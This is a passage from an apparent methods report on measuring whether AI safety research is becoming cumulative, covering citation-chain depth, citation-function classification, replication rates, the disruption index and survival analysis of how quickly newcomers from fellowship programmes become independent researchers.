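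Comparing texts can show whether connected researchers also work on similar problems. In *From Division to Unity*, Bao, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this for computational social science, which applies computing methods to social questions. They took the papers closest in meaning to the centre of the field and compared the field's share of those papers with its share of all papers. The field formed a distinct cluster between the early 2000s and 2014, then blended back into the older social sciences as those disciplines adopted its methods. Becoming less distinct can therefore be a sign of success, and the same could happen to AI safety if mainstream researchers adopt its methods.

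### Running the test on AI safety

An analyst could run the missing test on the conference classification. Its data begin only in 2019, which may be too late to show the threshold, so it would be better to add preprints and forum posts.

1. Build a cumulative network for the end of each year from safety papers alone, under both the narrow and the broad definition. Identify authors once by full name and once by first initial and surname. Full names tend to split one person into several, which breaks real connections, while initials tend to merge different people, which creates false ones.
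2. Plot ln E against ln N and estimate α from the slope. Check whether the slope changes, as it did for quantum computing.
3. Calculate P and S for every year. Look for a peak in S followed by a rise in P.
4. Repeat the calculation without papers that have more than, say, ten authors.
5. Repeat it with links that expire after five years. Citron and Way found that short-lived links could delay the giant group or prevent it from forming, although quantum computing passed even with a five-year limit.
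6. Draw an equal number of random papers from the same conferences each year and run the same test on them.

The last comparison matters most, because machine-learning researchers collaborate widely and move between topics. If random papers become connected as quickly as safety papers, the pattern reflects machine learning in general rather than safety research in particular. To test the effect of team size, the analyst can also reassign authors to papers at random, keeping each paper's number of authors and each author's number of papers fixed. If α stays the same, larger teams can explain its value.

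If α stays near 1 and the groups remain separate in every version, that would be evidence for the pre-threshold phase, provided the data are reasonably complete. If α is clearly above 1 and P is large, AI safety has probably left the earliest part of its curve. That result would not distinguish the accelerating phase from the saturating one, because the cumulative network includes old links and would stay connected even if returns fell.

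### Connection and returns

A field can be connected without having rising returns. In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008), Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues related new publications to new authors and found that some fields have increasing returns and others have decreasing returns. Their result concerns papers per author, which can rise while each paper contributes less.

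When researchers collaborate closely, additional studies may contribute less. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that as scientists share more data, methods and collaborators, they trust one another's results more, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence because their results are less independent. For example, ten teams that use the same flawed safety test can reach the same wrong conclusion.

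A field's size can also make it harder for new ideas to spread. Chu and Evans's *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that publish many papers a year, the most-cited work tends to stay the most cited, and it is hard for new papers to get attention unless they refer to it. If AI safety follows this pattern, its network could keep getting denser while new ideas spread less easily.

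## Testing whether new papers build on earlier results

One reason a returns curve might steepen is that each result makes the next one easier to reach. If that is happening in AI safety, new papers should depend on the findings and methods of earlier ones. Counting citations isn't enough to test this, because an author may cite a paper to use its method, to compare results with it, or only to mention that it exists. A research community can therefore be well connected by citations even if few of its papers build on earlier results.

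Four measures give some evidence of whether new papers build on earlier results. From weakest to strongest, they are: the share of references that go to earlier safety papers, the length of citation chains, the share of citations in which the new paper uses the cited paper's method or result, and independent replication. An analyst can compute the first two from reference lists alone, but a person or a language model has to read the papers for the other two.

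### Two fields with equal citation totals

Suppose two fields have seven papers each, numbered in order of publication. In both, papers 1 and 2 cite nothing in the field and every later paper cites two earlier ones, so each field has ten citations.

| Paper | Cites in field A | Depth in A | Cites in field B | Depth in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
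| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 1, 2 | 1 | 4, 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 1, 2 | 1 | 4, 6 | 4 |

A paper that cites nothing in its field has a depth of 0. Any other paper's depth is one more than the greatest depth among the papers it cites. The greatest depth in a field is therefore the length of its longest citation chain, which is 1 in field A and 4 in field B (7 cites 6, which cites 4, which cites 3, which cites 1). In field A, the later papers cite only the two founding papers. Citation counts would make field A look stronger, because its top two papers have five citations each and no paper in field B has more than two.

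Depth can also mislead, because it counts citations that only mention earlier work. If later authors in field A all apply a method from paper 1, while those in field B only list their predecessors in the introduction, field A is more cumulative. Removing the mere mentions and recomputing depth corrects for this. If the only citations in field B that involve using a result are paper 3's citation of paper 1 and paper 4's citation of paper 3, the field's longest chain shrinks from 4 to 2.

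### References to earlier safety papers

The inward share is the fraction of a field's references that go to earlier papers in the field. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) gives figures for a literature of 181 papers on drawing insights from tables of data. These papers contain 8,473 references, of which 959 go to other papers in the set, an inward share of 11%.

A low inward share in AI safety means that most authors are still starting from work done outside the field. A rising share fits the accelerating phase, but the share would also rise simply because the field had grown and authors had more safety papers to cite. Of all the papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019, safety papers made up 0.55% by the end of 2020 and 3.0% by the end of 2025. If authors had picked their references from these papers at random, the inward share would have risen 5.5-fold. The analyst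 should therefore divide the inward share by safety's share of the papers available to cite, and check whether that ratio rises.

A high ratio can be a bad sign, because it may come from a closed circle of authors who cite one another. Kang and colleagues found that such subfields collapse more often. The ratio also means little if the compilers of a set chose papers by their citations, as in the database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*.

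### The length of citation chains

Papers normally cite only earlier work, so an analyst can find every paper's depth by going through the field once in date order. The median depth of each year's papers is more informative than the longest chain, which a few unusual papers can determine. The analyst can also use main path analysis, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications*, describe as a way to trace a field's dominant lines of research. This usually involves counting how many chains run through each citation and following the route with the highest counts. The analyst can then read the papers along that route to check whether each one needed the one before it.

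Citation chains also lengthen automatically as a field grows. If each new paper cites one earlier paper at random, the expected depth is 5.2 for the 100th paper and 7.5 for the 1,000th, even though no paper builds on another's results. To correct for this, the analyst can shuffle the citations while keeping each paper's date and its numbers of references and citations. Only depth beyond that of the shuffled networks counts as evidence that papers build on earlier results. The shuffle should also keep the ages of cited papers about the same, because citing recent preprints produces longer chains than citing classics.

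Liu and colleagues consider citation structure only an indirect proxy for how ideas change. In astronomy, research on planets around other stars gradually moved from the language of stellar physics to that of planet formation and habitability. Researchers kept citing the founding studies of stars, so the citation network largely hid the change. Alignment researchers who still cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may likewise be working on different problems from the ones it describes.

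### How authors use the papers they cite

*Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) is the most detailed study of citation function in a field close to AI safety. It covers natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Two trained annotators independently labelled each citation in a sample with one of seven functions, and the team then resolved the differences. They also marked whether each citation was essential to understanding the new paper's contribution or only positioned the paper among related work.

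| Function | What the author does with the cited paper | Labelled examples | Essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Gives relevant information about the topic | 1,021 | 0% |
| Uses | Uses its data or methods | 365 | 98% |
| Comparison or contrast | Points out similarities or differences | 344 | 23% |
| Motivation | Cites it to show a need for the work | 98 | 7% |
| Future | Names it as a possible next step | 68 | 0% |
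| Continuation | Expands the author's own earlier work | 51 | 90% |
| Extends | Extends its data or methods | 22 | 95% |

Of the 1,969 examples, 1,436 came from 52 papers. The rest came from a search for the rarer functions, so the table overstates how common those functions are.

Jurgens and colleagues then trained a classifier on these examples and some from an older dataset. Its inputs included the citation's place in the paper, the wording around it, the topic and how often the author returned to the same reference. In tests it identified the right function about 59% of the time. The best earlier method they could reproduce scored 37%, and labeling every citation as background would have scored 33%. Many errors occurred where the citing sentence looked like background and only the sentence before it showed that the author had used the cited data.

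They applied the classifier to 134,127 citations among 21,474 papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. Over time, authors devoted a growing share of their citations to work they used and a shrinking share to comparisons (correlation with year −0.90). The share of background citations rose, but the combined share of comparison and background citations fell (−0.66), as did the share of positioning citations as a whole (−0.45).

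Authors also increasingly cited the same papers. The average number of citations per year rose steadily for papers that others used (a correlation of 0.89) and for papers that others compared against (0.73). In 1991, authors working on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, compared their work with scattered papers, none of which received more than three such citations that year. By 2000, most comparisons were with a small core of papers.

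Jurgens and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus. They draw on the sociologist Randall Collins, who used the term "rapid discovery science" for fields whose members agree on topics and methods, build on earlier techniques, and move to new problems instead of contesting old results. On this view, authors do less to compare and position their work because they no longer need to defend their approach.

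The rise in "uses" citations and the convergence on shared papers are good evidence that the field had become cumulative. The evidence for consensus is weaker. Positioning citations rose briefly between 2009 and 2011, when the main conferences stopped limiting the length of reference lists, so a formatting rule can change the mix of citation types. The mix also depends on venue, since conference papers contain proportionally more comparisons than workshop papers. The correlations measure how steady a trend was but don't show its size.

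Applying the result to alignment raises another problem. Authors may make few comparisons because they agree on one standard test, which would suggest a mature field, or because no two groups measure the same thing, which would suggest a field that has not reached its threshold. A fall in comparisons is therefore informative only if the remaining ones concentrate on the same works.

### Repeating the study for alignment

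A language model could now replace the classifier and read much more of the text around each citation. In *The backbone of science*, Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in five fields, using two differently worded prompts to have a model pick out the references essential to each paper. In natural language processing, the model kept 20% of 22,711 citations with one prompt and 21% with the other.

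The model often selected different references when the prompt asked for significant ones than when it asked for inspirational ones. For papers where it picked at least a few references, the number in both lists averaged 30% of the number in either. Two lists of four references that share two would score 33%. In network science, 484 papers cited a well-known method for finding groups in networks. The model selected that citation 67 times as significant and 146 times as inspirational. Each cited paper's total was far more stable, and papers with many selected citations under one prompt usually had many under the other. An analyst can therefore trust a model more to identify which safety papers others build on than to judge whether a particular citation shows building.

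Jeong and colleagues also found that growth in citations can overstate growth in use. In quantum computing and gravitational-wave research, the average number of citations per paper rose quickly, but the number the model classified as important rose much more slowly. If AI safety follows the same pattern, its inward share could rise even if new papers build on earlier results no more than before.

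The only change the seven functions need for alignment is to split "Uses" into two categories, one for tools, datasets and models and one for findings. A researcher who downloads a published set of harmful prompts saves time but doesn't rely on the earlier paper's findings. Passing mentions also need a clear definition. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a model score how far safety papers engage with AI ethics and vice versa. Their scale runs from 1 (never addressed) through 2 (named or cited in passing) and 3 (engages with the other field's positions) to 4 (the central topic). The same four levels would work for scoring one safety paper's engagement with another.

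Errors in classification shrink real trends, but a hand-labelled sample makes it possible to correct them. If the model recognises a share t of true "uses" citations and wrongly gives that label to a share f of the others, then

true share = (measured share − f) / (t − f)

With t = 70% and f = 10%, a measured rise from 22% to 28% corresponds to a true rise from 20% to 30%. The sample should cover both early and late years, because authors' phrasing changes over time. The analyst should also compare conference papers with conference papers and forum posts with forum posts, so that a shift between venues isn't mistaken for a change in how people work.

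### Independent replication

Replication is the strongest of the four measures because researchers can build on a result that is wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study that looked for replication in ten alignment papers. Four were on training models with human feedback, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth.

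The 95% interval for the share of papers that cite such a check runs from 0% to 27.8%. If the true share were 28%, a random sample of ten would still contain no such paper about 4% of the time. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling, not for anything the coder may have missed, so its upper limit doesn't prove Navaie's claim that the practice cannot be common even allowing for undercounting. Navaie coded all the papers alone, so nobody can tell how often a second coder would have disagreed. The full study will have at least 30 papers and two coders. If it also finds none, the upper limit will drop to about 11%.

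A bigger limitation is that the pilot looked for checks only in the paper that made the claim. Other teams usually test a claim after publication, too late for that paper to cite their results. The pilot therefore shows that authors rarely get an outside check before they publish, but not how often other teams check the claim afterward.

To measure how often earlier results are tested and hold up, an analyst can start with papers at least two years old and search everything that cites them for tests of their central claims. Suppose there are 100 such papers, other teams have tested the central claims of 20, and 14 of those claims held up. The attempt rate is 20%, and the success rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 85%. Both rates matter because a field can have no failed replications simply because nobody attempts any. The success rate is probably too high, since researchers often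 don't publish failed attempts.

A replication should count as independent only if the two teams share no authors. Teams that reuse the original code, model and test questions may repeat the original mistake, the danger Duede and Evans describe. A failed replication does not necessarily mean the original result was wrong, since a result from a 2023 model may have been correct but not apply to a 2026 model. A higher rate of replication attempts would suggest that researchers agree on what counts as testing a claim, and so that the field has left its pre-threshold phase. It would not show whether returns are still rising.

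### When the most-cited papers stop changing

A field can build too heavily on earlier work. Chu and Evans argue that the most-cited papers in large fields stay dominant because readers are overloaded and new ideas arrive so fast that they crowd each other out. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The least-cited half's share of citations fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%.

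To test for this, the analyst ranks a year's 50 most-cited papers, ranks them again by the next year's citations, and computes the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the change in a paper's rank and n is the number of papers. If five papers ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 become 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Across subjects, Chu and Evans's model predicts a correlation of 0.25 when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000.

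The most-cited papers also reach that rank faster in larger fields. Among papers from 1980 that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1%, the typical one took 9 years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field with 100,000. In the large fields, papers that did not become highly cited right away seldom did so later.

A stable list could also be a healthy sign. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, acknowledge that young fields may try several directions, settle on a fruitful set of core papers and grow as a result. They cannot rule this out directly, but they doubt that one set of papers could guide a field well for decades. When they control for subject and year, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The raw figures imply an increase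 of about 0.25, so the controls remove more than half of the apparent effect of size.

Following the same authors over time gives better evidence for crowding. In electrical engineering, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 1% of papers when the field was ten times larger. Experienced researchers changed their citing habits too, so newcomers don't account for the whole effect.

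AI safety's place in this range depends on how the field is defined. Under the narrow definition, it is at the small end, with 744 papers accepted at the three main conferences in 2025. Under the broad definition, ETO's total works out to more than 9,000 articles a year. Safety researchers also have to keep up with machine learning in general, so they may be as overloaded as researchers in a much larger field.

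### The disruption index

The disruption index is meant to show whether a paper replaces the work it cites or adds to it. Among later papers, let i be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only its references. Then

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

With i = 20, j = 10 and k = 70, D is 0.10. The maximum of 1 means that all the later papers cite the paper and none cite its sources, and the minimum of −1 means that every later paper that cites it also cites its sources. Chu and Evans's model predicts a positive D for 49% of papers in fields that publish 1,000 papers a year, 27% in fields that publish 10,000 and 13% in fields that publish 100,000.

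Researchers dispute whether disruptiveness has declined across science. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk defend their 2023 finding that it has. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues attribute the decline to missing data. If a database has no references for the paper in the example, the 30 papers that cite it all count towards i, the other 70 drop out of the calculation, and D jumps from 0.10 to 1. Holst and colleagues also shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's year and its numbers of references and citations. The decline remained almost unchanged. They say this is because a paper without recorded references still has none after the shuffle.

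Park and colleagues reply that they still find a substantial decline when they use the critics' own dataset, metric and exclusions. They add that about 20% of the critics' sample consists of editorials, obituaries, product reviews, children's books and other non-research items, which naturally have no references. The decline is therefore probably not just an artefact, but the critics are right that missing references distort the index. Anyone computing it for AI safety should leave out items without recorded references and check a sample of the rest against the original documents.

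Even with perfect data, a low score is poor evidence of saturation. In the invented field B, papers 4 and 5 both cite paper 3 together with one of its references, so paper 3 scores −1, the lowest possible value. In field A, nobody cites paper 3, and it scores 0. The index therefore ranks a paper that later work built on below one that nobody cited. A falling average could mean that AI safety has started to accumulate results, or that it has stopped producing new ones.

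### Forum posts and missing citations

Citation databases miss many citations, even between ordinary papers. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* compared three ways of finding citations among the 181 papers on tables. Software that read the reference lists in the PDFs found 959, the database Semantic Scholar 809 and the database OpenAlex 109. Together they found 999 distinct citations. Missing citations do the most damage when tracing chains of papers, because a single gap breaks the chain. If each link has an 81% chance of being in the data, as with Semantic Scholar, a chain of five links is complete only 35% of the time. With the PDFs, it is complete about 82% of the time.

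Forum posts are harder to trace. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), the first version of the study by Kirchner and colleagues, notes that alignment researchers share ideas across several media for speed. If one paper leads to a forum post and the post leads to another paper, a database of papers shows no connection between the two papers. Alignment research would then seem to build on earlier results less than it does, especially in its early years and in theoretical work.

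An analyst can treat posts as papers and their hyperlinks as references. Many links are jokes or point to definitions, so the model should classify each link's function as it does for citations. Only links to earlier items should count, because authors can edit a post years later to add links to newer work, which creates loops that make the depth calculation fail. The data should also include comments, because some researchers publish their objections and failed replications there.

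Different versions of a work also have to be merged. According to a comment on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, the database missed two papers from a well-known interpretability series because their preprint copies had almost no citations. Readers presumably cited the web versions instead.

### A citation-network study of alignment

No one appears to have published a study of the citation network of alignment research. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead because they consider citations a noisy and imperfect sign of how researchers receive one another's ideas. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together*, a 2026 co-authorship study of 200 papers, suggested citation analysis as a complement. The conference classification lists it as possible future work.

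Such a study is feasible with existing data and tools:

1. Take the narrow and broad sets of safety papers and add preprints and forum posts. Choose them by content and never by whom they cite.
2. Extract references from the full texts, match them by title, merge versions and add any links that the databases have and the PDFs lack.
3. For each year, compute the inward share relative to safety's share of citable papers, and the median depth relative to shuffled networks.
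4. Have a language model classify a random sample of several thousand citations by function, correct the shares with hand-labelled examples, and recompute depth using only citations that use or extend a finding.
5. Follow 100 older papers forward to find independent tests of their central claims.
6. Compute the year-to-year correlation of the 50 most-cited works, and check whether the newest of them are still gaining citations.
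7. Repeat steps 3, 4 and 6 for a topic unrelated to safety at the same conferences, such as machine translation.

If authors rarely use earlier findings and chains are no deeper than expected by chance, AI safety is probably still in its pre-threshold phase. If both measures are rising faster than in the comparison topic and new papers keep entering the top 50, that suggests the field is in the accelerating phase. Heavy use of earlier findings and a fixed top 50 would suggest saturation, but a young field that has just settled on good core papers could produce the same result. To tell these apart, experts would have to judge whether recent papers built on that core still add as much as earlier ones did.

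## Measuring how quickly newcomers become independent researchers

Before a field passes its threshold, it has few mentors, and newcomers have to work out for themselves what good research looks like. Once researchers have methods that work, they can teach them, so the time a newcomer takes to lead projects without a supervisor should fall when the field passes its threshold.

The time newcomers take to become independent may rise again in a mature field. Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying for longer or specialising more narrowly, which makes them less capable alone and more reliant on teams. Biomedicine may show this effect. According to *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008),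 the average age at which researchers with PhDs won their first grant to lead a project from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. Stiffer competition for grants could also have caused this rise.

A long training time therefore fits both ends of the returns curve, and only the trend across cohorts can tell them apart.

### Tests of independence

| Test | What it captures | Main problem |
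|---|---|---|
| First paper as lead author | Doing most of the work on a project | A supervisor may have chosen the question |
| First paper as senior author | Supervising a project | Author order doesn't always follow seniority |
| First grant of one's own | A funder's trust in the person's plans | Company researchers don't need grants |
| Supervising others | Enough experience to guide someone | Programmes set the bar at different heights |
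| Founding a team | Setting a research agenda | Many leading researchers never do it |

The senior author is usually listed last. *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition* (2024) reports that about 62% of biomedical authors with a last-author paper had published one in the same year as their first paper. Hardly anyone leads a laboratory that early, but an experienced author looks like a beginner if a database splits their record in two.

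A stricter threshold reduces such errors. *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (2026) counts people as independent once they have three last-author papers, and measures how long they take to get there from their first publication. The change of role is gradual wherever the threshold is set. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) found that the balance between first- and last-author papers settles only around the eighth year of a faculty career.

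Grants and supervision are also flawed measures of independence. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 people after their first major grant from one NIH institute, and 43% never won another. SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, accepts mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student, so some of them are presumably still supervised themselves.

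van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, take a different approach and check whether a researcher has developed their own network of collaborators and their own topics. A simple version for AI safety would count people as independent once they have led two papers or substantial forum posts without any former mentor among the authors. This works for company staff and for people outside universities. It wrongly excludes those who keep working with a mentor by choice, so it makes sense to report the three-paper test as well.

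Established researchers who switch to AI safety are already independent when they arrive, so if more of them switch, the average time to independence falls even though nobody is learning faster. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which tracked 2.3 million scientists from their first paper to their first paper as team leader, left out everyone who started as a leader. An analyst of AI safety should likewise leave out researchers who arrive independent, or report them separately.

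### Following each cohort

The analyst groups people by the year they entered the field and records when each one first passes the test. Many won't have passed it yet. Leaving them out keeps only the fast ones, while counting them as failures treats someone who arrived last year like someone who has been trying for ten. Survival analysis avoids both mistakes by using each person only for the years in which the data cover them. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is

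S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

S(t) is the share of people who are not yet independent after t years, nᵢ is the number still under observation and not yet independent at the start of year i, and dᵢ is the number who become independent during that year. The table covers 100 invented newcomers, some of whom entered only a year or two ago.

| Year in the field | Not yet independent at start | Became independent | Rate | No data beyond this year | Estimated share not yet independent |
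|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 15 | 95% |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 20% | 14 | 76% |
| 3 | 50 | 15 | 30% | 10 | 53% |
| 4 | 25 | 10 | 40% | 15 | 32% |

An estimated 68% of newcomers become independent within four years, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A plain count gives 46%, because only 46 people have become independent so far. The median among those 46 is year three, but it takes until year four for half of all newcomers to become independent.

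Counting only the people who became independent also makes recent cohorts look faster than they are. Suppose 100 people enter every year and every cohort progresses at the rates in the table.

| Entered | Independent so far | Average time for those people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years ago | 68 | 2.9 years |
| 3 years ago | 47 | 2.4 years |
| 2 years ago | 24 | 1.8 years |
| 1 year ago | 5 | 1.0 year |

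Training has not changed, but it seems to have become almost three times as fast because the latest cohort has had only one year. Anyone in it who has become independent must have done so within that year.

Michelson (2022), in *Association of publication record and independent NIH funding*, followed 6,744 holders of early-career awards in biomedicine, of whom 46.7% went on to win an R01, the standard large NIH grant for an independent project. The median time among winners was 5.6 years, but only about 23% of the whole group had won an R01 by then.

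Michelson could not identify people who had left research, and thought there were few. In AI safety there may be many more, and the usual calculation overstates the share of newcomers who become independent when some leave. Suppose that 10 of 100 newcomers become independent in their first year and 30 leave, and that 30 of the remaining 60 become independent in their second. If the analyst treats the leavers as people whose data ran out, the estimate is 55%, but only 40 of the 100 have become independent. The analyst should instead count leaving as a separate outcome and report the share who leave.

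### What the training programmes report

Most data on newcomers comes from the organisers of training programmes, and nearly all of it concerns publications and jobs. In autumn 2026, Anthropic stated that more than 200 people had taken part in its Fellows Program since early 2025. Over 65% had published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows had joined the company full-time. An earlier Anthropic job advertisement put the figure at over 40%, but it counted job offers, so the difference doesn't show a decline. Fellows spend four months on projects that their mentors pitch to them, so a paper from the programme is weak evidence of independence.

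*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reports that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such roles or state how many graduates it counted. Two smaller programmes, LASR Labs and the Talos Fellowship, report that 90% and 70% of their alumni, respectively, went on to relevant work. Only Talos gives the numbers behind its percentage, 58 of 83.

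The best public data come from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, generated in May 2026, lists how many fellows have at least one paper in its alumni tracker. With each cohort's main programme and extension combined, the shares are 65% for cohort 5, 76% for cohort 6, 77% for cohort 7, 59% for cohort 8 and 14% for cohort 9. The drop after cohort 7 may reflect less time to publish, since MATS points out that cohort 9 had had about six months and cohort 6 about two years.

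The extension of cohort 8 shows how much a few months can change the share of alumni who have published. In a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 33% of the extension's 18 respondents had published. By the following May, the tracker had papers by 47 of 75 alumni, or 63%. The methods differ, but the survey was voluntary and attracted the more successful alumni, so its figure was probably too high if anything.

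*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, by Chris Clay, is the main outside count, and uses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. Clay quickly judged that about 80% were still working in AI safety, and calls this judgement directional. The profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention a safety fellowship. MATS also reports that about 80% of its own alumni are still working in AI safety, and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups.

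When many alumni don't reply to a survey, the share working on alignment could lie anywhere in a wide range. In its 2024 survey, MATS heard from 72 alumni, 46% of those it asked. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment and 29% were "conducting alignment research independently", 78% in all. The share among everyone asked would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing either, and 90% if all of them were.

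None of these percentages measures how many people lead research. A safety job may consist of running experiments that someone else designed, and "independently" in the survey can describe a person between jobs as well as one with an established agenda. Founding a start-up is closer to leading research, but many people lead research without founding anything. The closest thing to a published time comes from Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS. He writes in a comment under the audit that the programme's most important results, including fellows who reach leading roles, typically take 6 to 18 months after it ends. That is very fast compared with biomedicine, but it describes only the successes, and many fellows already had years of training. Nobody seems to have published times to independence for successive cohorts, so it is unknown whether newcomers to AI safety are becoming independent faster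 or slower than before.

Comparing participants with rejected applicants would help to show what the programmes themselves contribute. In medicine, *Evaluation of the academic achievements of clinician health services research scientists* used survival curves to compare scholars on a training programme with applicants it had turned down. For AI safety, the audit proposes using existing application scores to compare people just above and just below the cut-off. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 126 offers and 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026, so a comparison group already exists. With groups this small and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points, so the audit suggests pooling several programmes. A commenter objected that programmes exist mainly for their few best participants, about whom a comparison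 at the cut-off would reveal little.

### Applicants, mentors and what employers lack

For summer 2026, MATS had 2,203 applications and about 100 mentors, or 22 applicants per mentor. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% had applied before, which leaves about 16 new applicants per mentor. Applications have nearly doubled since cohort 6, despite a dip to 878 for cohort 7, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Publicity and stipends affect these numbers, and many people apply to several programmes.

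The supply of mentors is growing too. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025, more than 80 that autumn and more than 130 in spring 2026, though the last round also added biosecurity. Since a fairly new researcher can run a SPAR project, this growth is better evidence of an increase in junior mentors than in senior ones.

Employers mostly lack senior people. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They described a shortage of researchers who could supervise others, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. The hardest skill to find was research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and scope projects without constant guidance. Some added that three-month fellowships are too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well under close supervision, which is a good reason not to measure independence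 at the end of a fellowship. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also calls research management a substantial bottleneck, but it relies partly on a conversation with Kidd, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

Fast growth produces a shortage of mentors in any phase, so a shortage alone does not show that AI safety is before its threshold. If a field grows at a yearly rate g and nobody leaves, the share of its members with at least k years of experience is 1/(1 + g)^k. At 21% growth, the lower estimate for growth in technical staff, 47% of researchers have at least four years of experience. If the field doubles every year, only 6% do, and there are 15 juniors for each of them. The audit cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, at least twice the roughly 1,000 who work on alignment and control.

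### If newcomers become independent faster

Better teaching is the only one of the four explanations below that would be good evidence for the accelerating phase.

| Explanation | Quality of first independent work | Who speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | Same or higher | Trained people, more than similar people without the training |
| Lower standards | Lower | Everyone |
| More jobs | About the same | Everyone, through a shorter wait for a post |
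| AI agents doing the technical work | Same or higher | People who use agents heavily, mainly in projects with a lot of coding |

To test whether standards have fallen, experts can rate people's first independent papers from different years without knowing the dates. The existing evidence is reassuring but limited. In MATS (2026), mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. But mentors may adjust their expectations from year to year, and were rating supervised work.

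When newcomers become independent faster, comparing people admitted to training programmes with applicants who narrowly missed a place can show whether the cause is better teaching or more jobs. If it is more jobs, both groups should speed up equally. Recording both when people first do work of the required standard and when they get a post also helps, since extra jobs shorten only the wait between the two.

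To isolate the effect of AI agents, the analyst can compare heavy and light users within one programme, where the teaching is the same, and compare coding-heavy topics with theoretical ones. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Kidd, describes coding agents as lowering the engineering barrier to research. In its 2024 interviews, MATS found that most kinds of organisation mainly wanted people who could run experiments within an existing agenda, and agents now make that work easier. A newcomer may therefore produce a first paper sooner without getting better at choosing questions.

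### If newcomers become independent more slowly

AI agents could also lengthen the path to independence. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it. Several expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. If employers then expect more of each recruit, people will take longer to get a job even if they learn as quickly as before. A test based on the research people have led, rather than the jobs they hold, is less affected by such changes in hiring.

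The two explanations that matter most for AI safety's position on the curve are that there is more to learn, which suggests a mature field, and that there are too few mentors, which suggests a young or fast-growing one. If mentors are the constraint, newcomers who get plenty of a senior researcher's time should become independent about as fast as similar people did in earlier cohorts, and the delay should mainly affect everyone else. If there is more to learn, even well-mentored newcomers should take longer. Jones's argument also implies that researchers will specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams, while a shortage of mentors gives no particular reason to expect either change.

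## Measuring agreement on open problems

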